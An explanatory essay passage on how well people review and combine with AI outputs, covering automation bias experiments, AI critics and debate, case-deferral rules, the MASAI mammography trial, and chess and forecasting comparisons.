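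In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 46% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to it answered 71% correctly when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones, although they consulted it only about half the time. They followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident in their answers than people without the chatbot (77% against 65%), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

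Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person accepts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments recorded people's answers but could not measure how carefully people had thought. Some participants who "surrendered" may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, because the chatbot made errors that people naturally make. Such errors are especially hard for a human reviewer to notice, so an AI that made stranger mistakes might mislead fewer people.

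The break-even rule shows how well these participants reviewed the chatbot's answers. The table covers only puzzles on which they consulted the chatbot. The figures in its last column are minimums because they count every rejected error as fixed, although some participants replaced one wrong answer with another.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Break-even error rate of the AI |
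|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 20% | 7% | at least 27% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 25% | 20% | at least 44% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 28% | 33% | at least 54% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | at least 38% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | at least 16% |

If these reviewers had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time, they would have made its answers less accurate in every condition. Most were ordinary online participants solving puzzles, so experts reviewing their own kind of work may do much better.

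People can also fail to act on an error they can see. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

### Rejecting right answers

Algorithm aversion leads reviewers to reject right answers. Shaw and Nave trace the term to 2015 research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. This is a poor choice if the person makes even more mistakes. But research from 2019 found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks.

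Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore only partly remedies automation bias, because they may reject more of the AI's right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. In the extreme case, where a reviewer rejects right and wrong answers equally often, the share of wrong answers she corrects (f) is at most equal to the share of right answers she spoils (s), and she improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than half the time. The participants with 30 seconds per puzzle were roughly in this position.

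Giving people some control over an algorithm makes them more willing to use it, according to research described in the Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* But the advice becomes less valuable if they use that control badly. Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman found signs of this in a May 2026 study of an American investment service, which Swedroe describes in *AI Meets DIY*. Customers could ask the service's AI, built on ChatGPT models, for a portfolio, request changes and decide whether to invest. The data covered 3,141 conversations and 4,535 recommended portfolios from February to June 2024.

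The researchers judged each portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates. After two quarters, each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio (about 0.98 instead of 1.00), and naming a particular stock or fund with a 9.5% lower ratio. These portfolios were riskier but had no higher returns. Investors tended to steer the AI towards fewer stocks and towards those that had recently risen.

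Investors did not make up for these losses when they chose among the recommended portfolios. They put money into about 10% of them, and those later had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they passed over. They were more likely to invest when the AI's language was optimistic, although its tone was unrelated to the portfolio's quality. More sophisticated investors avoided the loss linked to naming a stock, but not the losses linked to sending more messages or choosing among portfolios.

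These results are associations, since nobody randomly assigned investors to write more messages. People who wrote more may have wanted riskier portfolios from the start. But differences between investors can't explain why the last portfolio did worse than the first within a single conversation. Two quarters is also a short time to judge an investment, because extra risk may pay off later. The study had no portfolio chosen by the AI alone. The first recommendation comes closest, and further human input made it worse on average.

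### More output than anyone can read

Careful review takes time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that contractors paid by OpenAI took a median of about 50 minutes to review each short piece of code written by ChatGPT. At that speed, a reviewer can check nine or ten pieces in an eight-hour day. If an AI produces 40 pieces a day and she has to review them all, she has only 12 minutes for each.

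She could instead check a random ten thoroughly and let the other 30 through. Her f and s would both fall to about a quarter of their former values, so review would do about a quarter as much good or harm, and her break-even point would stay the same. Skimming all 40 is riskier because it can make her worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment points to that danger. People with 30 seconds per puzzle who consulted the chatbot rejected slightly more of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Some of the answers counted as rejected may come from puzzles on which people ran out of time, and the change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was not statistically significant. But the time limit clearly reduced accuracy. When the chatbot was wrong, people under time pressure rejected its answer and found the right one in 6% of cases,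 and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 14%.

Fatigue may make this worse over months. The Straits Times describes an eight-month study of generative AI at an American technology company, where a surge in productivity came with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". A study like this can't separate the effect of reviewing AI output from other changes at work, but it covers a much longer period than laboratory experiments.

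### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers who seldom do a task themselves may become worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated this at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An important measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The centres began using AI regularly at the end of 2021, after which their doctors performed some colonoscopies with it and some without.

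The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the change with 648 done without AI after it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

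The study lasted only about seven months, so "loss of skill" may be too strong. Doctors may have searched less attentively because they were used to the AI pointing things out, and they might recover quickly without it. The Decoder notes that the study was also observational and involved just one AI system. Other changes at the centres around the end of 2021 could have contributed to the drop.

The study compared doctors working without AI before and after they were exposed to it, so it does not show that patients did worse when doctors used AI. A decline in unaided skill might not matter much for accuracy if an AI is always available and accurate, but it matters a great deal if the doctor is there to catch the AI's misses. Her f would then fall slowly, and nobody would notice unless the hospital tested her without AI. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring doctors' performance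 and having them practise regularly without AI. Airline pilots similarly fly manually from time to time.

### What helps reviewers

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't simply adopt it. The experiments cited in *Human-AI Complementarity* found that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance on AI advice. The requirement also gives an organisation the records it needs to find out whether its reviewers are improving the results.

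But people who answer first may then stick to their own answers, as the kidney doctors often did. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. In the trial with customised GPT-4, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about as well as those who answered first. So the best order probably depends on the AI. Judging first makes most sense when the AI is often wrong or when its errors could do serious harm, since it mainly protects against accepting wrong answers. It also takes more time, because reviewers have to do the whole task themselves.

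#### Feedback and warnings about particular cases

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, and also followed more of its right answers. General warnings don't produce both improvements. The break-even error rate fell from at least 38% to at least 16%. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which of them helped. But its randomised evidence supports the idea, suggested by the reanalysis of the pooled experiments, that people need to learn when the AI is wrong.

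A warning can also direct attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial with planted errors, with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

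This result is promising for augmentation, but the trial did not compare the doctors with the AI alone. If three other models can tell which recommendations are wrong, they might also be able to correct those recommendations without a doctor. Natural errors may be harder for the models to detect than planted ones, especially if similar training leads them all to make the same mistake.

#### Evidence that people can check

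An AI's explanation can help a reviewer find an error or persuade her to accept it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by a team at Google DeepMind, tested this on 280 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI, for which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict. The fact-checker alone judged 60% of them correctly, while human raters without assistance judged 69% correctly. Other raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, which included its search results, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

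Only one version of the AI fact-checker's help clearly improved the raters' overall accuracy, raising it to 73%. This version showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. Raters with this evidence were correct 79% of the time when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71% without help, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict brought accuracy to about 86% when the fact-checker was right but significantly reduced accuracy when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

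A quotation probably helps because the rater can compare it directly with the sentence. An argument for a verdict is harder to check and can more easily mislead the rater. In a later round, when raters had become more skilled, seeing the AI's full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than working without it.

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists diagnosed more accurately when AI showed its reasoning. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions, with or without GPT-4. Seeing GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over no AI. Seeing its answer with little or no explanation raised accuracy by 5 points, and seeing a ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists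 who saw the list followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% for those who saw the reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning helps doctors identify its errors. The comparison with unexplained answers supports this less, because radiologists followed wrong unexplained answers just as rarely, in 25% to 31% of cases. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), so radiologists who saw that reasoning received better advice. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the analysis included only cases where all versions of the advice were equally right or wrong.

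GPT-4 alone was 80% accurate, which was higher than every group of radiologists. The radiologists who saw its reasoning accepted at least 91% of its right diagnoses and rejected 70% of its wrong ones. Since they still finished below 80%, they can have corrected at most about 37% of the wrong diagnoses. So in nearly half or more of the cases where they rejected a wrong diagnosis, they correctly suspected an error but did not find the right diagnosis. Better explanations of the AI's answer would not necessarily help them find it.

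### Critiques written by AI

Another approach uses a second AI to look for errors and lets a person judge what it finds. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. It did so because it trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and if raters overlooked a bug, the training could reward buggy code.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, describe them, and rate several critiques of the altered code. The researchers then trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that would get high ratings. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases.

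CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. The researchers therefore tested reviews by contractors who started with its comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any.

| Reviewer | Real problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | fewest | fewest |
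| CriticGPT alone | about as many as the team | most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | about as many as CriticGPT | in between |

Contractors clearly found more problems with CriticGPT than without it. Whether they improved on CriticGPT alone depends on how much false alarms matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* counts the study as a failure to exceed the AI's own performance, which is fair if only real bugs matter. But for the same number of real problems, contractors using CriticGPT reported fewer false ones than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues could also make CriticGPT more cautious, which reduced its false alarms but made it miss more real problems. No level of caution let CriticGPT alone match the team's balance between the two. The people mainly filtered out CriticGPT's mistakes.

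The study used short pieces of code, and many of the bugs were artificial. It also did not test whether models trained on the improved reviews would write better code. The critic it tested dates from 2024, and if a newer one raised few false alarms, human reviewers would have much less to filter out.

Later studies have had two AIs criticise each other while a person judges the argument. In the Google DeepMind experiments, opposing arguments about whether a sentence was accurate did not help raters, who may have ignored them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had more success with longer debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three rounds, and a layperson chose between them. The researchers arranged for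 about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

Judges chose the true statement 41% of the time before a debate between copies of an AI model and 58% afterwards. When a single copy argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve (51% before, 49% after). False arguments seem to do less damage when another copy argues against them. Combining several judges' answers by weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

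Even so, 58% is not much better than guessing between two statements. GPT-5.2, one of the models that Carro and colleagues used as a "weaker" judge, was right 85% of the time before debate and 90% afterwards. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers had included many of them for holding a false belief, and GPT-5.2 had no such handicap in this test. But it suggests that debate helped people without making them better judges than a current AI. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, became less accurate after debate, falling from 85% to 79%, although this could be due to chance.

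At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, an AI commented on reviews that people had written, and the revised reviews were more specific and informative, according to research cited in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026). This made the reviews more useful to authors, but it does not show that decisions about which papers to accept improved.

Another conference, AAAI-26, had an AI write additional reviews of its papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how a second language model checked those reviews for problems, without being told that an AI had written them. The researchers inspected every review it flagged. This saves a great deal of reading, but the second model did not have the papers. It could detect that a review was careless or inappropriate, but not that a plausible sentence misdescribed an experiment, so the researchers might never inspect a review with only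 that kind of error.

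## Dividing cases between people and AI

Because a reviewer has to judge every answer the AI gives, she can change right answers to wrong ones. A deferral rule can spare her from judging most answers if it estimates whether the AI or the person is less likely to be wrong on each case, and assigns the case accordingly.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard.

| | AI right | Doctor right |
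|---|---|---|
| 800 easy scans | 760 (95%) | 680 (85%) |
| 200 hard scans | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| All 1,000 scans | 880 | 830 |

If the AI reads the easy scans and the doctor reads the hard ones, the clinic gets 760 + 150 = 910 right. This is synergy, because the total is 30 more than the AI gets alone and 80 more than the doctor gets alone. The doctor also reads only a fifth of the scans. She is less accurate than the AI overall, but she improves the result because she is better on a group of cases that the rule can identify. If a new model got 80% of the hard scans right, it would get 920 right on its own, and sending those scans to the doctor would result in ten fewer right answers.

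### How sorting errors use up the gain

The rule in this example recognises every hard scan. A real one makes mistakes, and easy scans outnumber hard ones four to one, so even a small error rate sends many easy scans to the doctor. Compared with leaving everything to the AI, each hard scan she receives adds 0.15 right answers on average, and each easy scan she receives loses 0.10. If the wrongly sorted scans are typical of their group, the number of right answers is

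880 + 30 × (share of hard scans sent to the doctor) − 80 × (share of easy scans sent to the doctor)

| Hard scans sent to the doctor | Easy scans sent to the doctor | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 910 |
| 90% | 10% | 899 |
| 80% | 20% | 888 |
| 70% | 30% | 877 |
| 20% | 20% (a random 200 scans) | 870 |

A rule that sorts 80% of each group correctly keeps only 8 of the 30 extra right answers. If it sorts less than about 73% correctly, the clinic would do better to use the AI alone.

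A simple way to divide cases is to send people the ones on which the AI is least confident. This works if the AI is more often wrong when it is less confident, and if people do better than the AI on those cases. A scan may be too blurred for either the AI or a doctor to read, and then sending it to the doctor wastes the doctor's time. Sorting by confidence also means that people never see the cases where the AI is confident but wrong, a problem that average accuracy doesn't reveal.

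### Learning to defer

In an older method called rejection learning, a model can decline to answer, usually at a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on who answers instead. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel generalised this method to "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Their model learns when to pass a case to a person, and it is trained as part of a system that includes that person.

The training data consist of past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer a person gave. A program uses them to train a classifier, which answers cases, together with a router, which decides whether the classifier or a person answers each case. The program counts an error when the router keeps a case that the classifier gets wrong or passes on a case that the person gets wrong. Because the two train together, the classifier can neglect cases that people handle well and concentrate on the rest.

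Finding the best pair of classifier and router is hard even when each separates cases with a single straight boundary. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) shows that, in this setting, finding a pair that makes no errors on the training data is NP-hard even when one exists, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large dataset. Campagner and colleagues cite later work by De Toni and others, which found that achieving synergy through deferral is computationally infeasible in general. These are worst-case results, so a hospital could still find a router that is good enough to help.

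Collecting the data may be a bigger obstacle in practice, because people have to answer many cases without AI help so that the router can learn where they do well.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest randomised test of an AI that allocates cases comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support.

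In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk examinations.

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers. The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant rise in false alarms.

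Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not always better. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases).

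MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. This design is useful when the new method has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time. The researchers decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers, so the new method would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new method passed narrowly.

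The same interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a plausible range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the counts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening. The detection rates imply about 75 more in the AI group, whereas interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI, the rest might have surfaced at a later screening, or never. An expert position paper, *European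 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not invaded nearby tissue and are less clearly useful to find.

The trial tested the AI's scores and marks together with the new division of work, but the two probably had different effects. Giving most examinations to one reader saved time, but it can't easily explain the extra cancers detected, because no woman in the AI group had more readers than she would have had under standard screening. The scores and marks probably helped radiologists find them.

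In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, in about half as many readings, which is good evidence of augmentation. The trial provides no evidence about synergy, because no group used AI alone. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case by itself, which it would do under full deferral.

Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, did assess AI alone. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed on a par with two radiologists. This suggests that the AI in MASAI might also have done well alone. However, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* warns that results depend on the AI tool and how clinics use it.

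### Why AI predictions did not help radiologists on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) compared AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists with AI on the same cases. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI's probability for each possible finding. Some radiologists read the same patient's X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings.

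The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. So the radiologists and the AI each had useful information that the other lacked, but the radiologists did not combine the two well.

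Although the average effect was flat, predictions helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors in how radiologists weighed the evidence.

Radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fitted their answers, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88, where 1 would be correct for each. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it can't by itself explain the harm, because someone who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

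They also showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled, which can lead a person to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, and the AI's estimate is 30%. A radiologist who treats the 30% as independent evidence becomes more confident, because it is well above 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would go from 60% to about 67%. But the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower estimate than she did, which may be a reason to lower hers. In about 22% of the assessments, treating the AI as independent implied a change in the wrong direction.

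### Either the radiologist or the AI

These errors explain why radiologists with AI were rarely the best choice. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone was more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them less accurate. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with AI.

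Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate how best to divide cases of possible airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) between radiologists and AI. They valued a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of missing a finding. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. As the cost rose, more cases went to radiologists, up to 51%, and most of those radiologists would not see the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues write that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

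This conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors. If they combined the evidence perfectly and a miss cost $10,000, the best policy would give 79% of cases to radiologists with AI and the other 21% to AI alone. Training that corrected the errors might therefore help more than a better router, but the experiment did not test such training.

Nobody has tried the calculated policy in a clinic. It considers one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read just as well if they received only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. The AI also dates from 2019. A newer system that could use the clinical history along with the image would remove one of the advantages that made radiologists worth including.

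### A direct test in fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) went further and tested the policy they had calculated. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. Participants could search the web and said they used outside sources for most statements.

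In the first stage, 1,501 people saw the AI's probability for every statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone. But when the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, whereas following the AI would have been no better than chance. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. The researchers calculated that the AI should decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and that people should decide the rest. They predicted that this division would be 75.1% accurate.

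New participants then worked under several arrangements in random order.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements produced synergy, with the best arrangement beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. This gain was small but statistically clear, and the result came close to the prediction. The pooled experiments provided only suggestive evidence that dividing work helps, because their tasks and participants differed. This experiment changed only the arrangement and kept the people, task and AI the same.

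Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received made no clear difference. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing well whether a person or the AI judged each statement. A statistical formula that used both the AI's probability and the person's estimate for every statement would have reached 75.3%, so a more elaborate combination could have added little.

People also overruled the AI too often, but for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave its probability roughly the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have added only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice,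 while amateurs do the reverse, but two experiments on such different tasks can't establish that.

#### With a newer model

A 2026 revision of the paper estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The researchers ran the new model on 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the new model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probability for every statement and made the final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

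The best division would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its estimated advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. For every 1,000 statements, people would check 139 to gain about four right answers. That is about 35 checks for each extra right answer, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o.

Even the gain of 0.4 points is uncertain. The researchers examined 20 statements on which the new model disagreed with the database and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Some of people's apparent corrections of the model may therefore not be real corrections. People had also been able to look things up when GPT-4o could not, and a model with web access removes much of that advantage.

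## The human contribution in chess and forecasting as AI improved

In the fact-checking estimates, a single change of model removed most of the benefit of adding people. Chess and forecasting have clear scores, so their records show how the human contribution changed over several generations of AI.

### Freestyle chess

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which people could enter in teams with other players or with computers.

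Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes a tournament in which teams of people and computers outplayed even the strongest computers on their own. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at getting their machines to look deeply into positions. He concludes that, when both players have a machine, a weak player with a better process beats a strong player with a worse one.

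The first result is good evidence of synergy in 2005, when the best computers were already at least as strong as the best people. The second is much weaker evidence about process, because it comes from one winning team with three computers, and nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs. The team members were amateur chess players but, by Kasparov's account, experts at operating chess computers.

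*The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, misdates the amateurs' win to the 1990s and uses it to argue that people working with machines can improve all sorts of results. But a tournament played with the chess programs of 2005 is weak evidence about other kinds of work, or even about chess with later programs.

### Correspondence chess

The best human players would now lose nearly every game against a modern chess program, or engine. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes how wins have become rarer in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won his with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came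 from a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win.

Edwards also gives examples of what a person could add. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, he played a new twelfth move he had prepared beforehand. The move seemed to lose a piece when an engine searched only a short way ahead, but further analysis showed that White would win with a bishop capture four moves later. In another game, the top line from the engines of the time won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to detect.

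In both games, a person chose which continuations the engine should analyse. Chess has so many continuations that this guidance can be valuable, especially in the opening, which a player can study for weeks beforehand. Players can also run several engines, compare their recommendations and learn which positions each one misjudges.

One argument against a human contribution is that Edwards won both games before powerful neural-network engines arrived. His example of what people might still do is a game from the world final, in which he manoeuvred for dozens of moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. He believes the engines couldn't search far enough ahead to find this plan, but the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. An engine might also ignore such a plan because the plan achieves nothing.

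The draws don't prove that people add nothing. If an engine never loses, a person has no losses to prevent, and better human ideas may not be enough to force a win against another engine. The wins are also hard to interpret because both players had engines. A win shows that one combination of person and engine beat another, but not that it would have beaten an engine alone.

A direct test would match strong correspondence players, using their usual engines, against the same engines running unattended. Both sides would need equally powerful computers and the same number of days per move, and a fixed rule would choose the move whenever the unattended engines disagreed. Half the games could start from the normal position, so the players could use their opening preparation. The other half could start from unbalanced positions to produce fewer draws, with each side playing both colours.

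The match would have to be long. If 190 of 200 games ended in draws, the human side would need to win at least nine of the other ten to make chance an unlikely explanation. Without such a match, the evidence that people still improve on engines is weak, and has become weaker as engines have improved.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting bots caught up with professionals much more suddenly. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots built on language models answer questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for ten leading bots, chosen for their results on other questions.

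| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero |

The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what actually happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.26% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the −0.26 gap, so it could easily be chance.

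The two teams reached similar scores in different ways. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions in the spring tournament, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, although that comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

The best individual forecasters were still people. Nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Since the Pro and bot teams scored nearly the same, combining forecasts probably helped the bots more than the Pros. But adding weaker bots eventually made the bot team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

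Bots have also improved in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. The Cup has hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

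### How separate the two sides are

These tournaments are meant to compare people alone with AI alone, but the human forecasters may be using AI themselves. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros did so, the Metaculus results compare people using AI with AI alone, and the lead of people using AI fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year.

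AI forecasts can contain human judgement too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where traders' bets set a price that can be read as a probability, and the AI systems have access to that price. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

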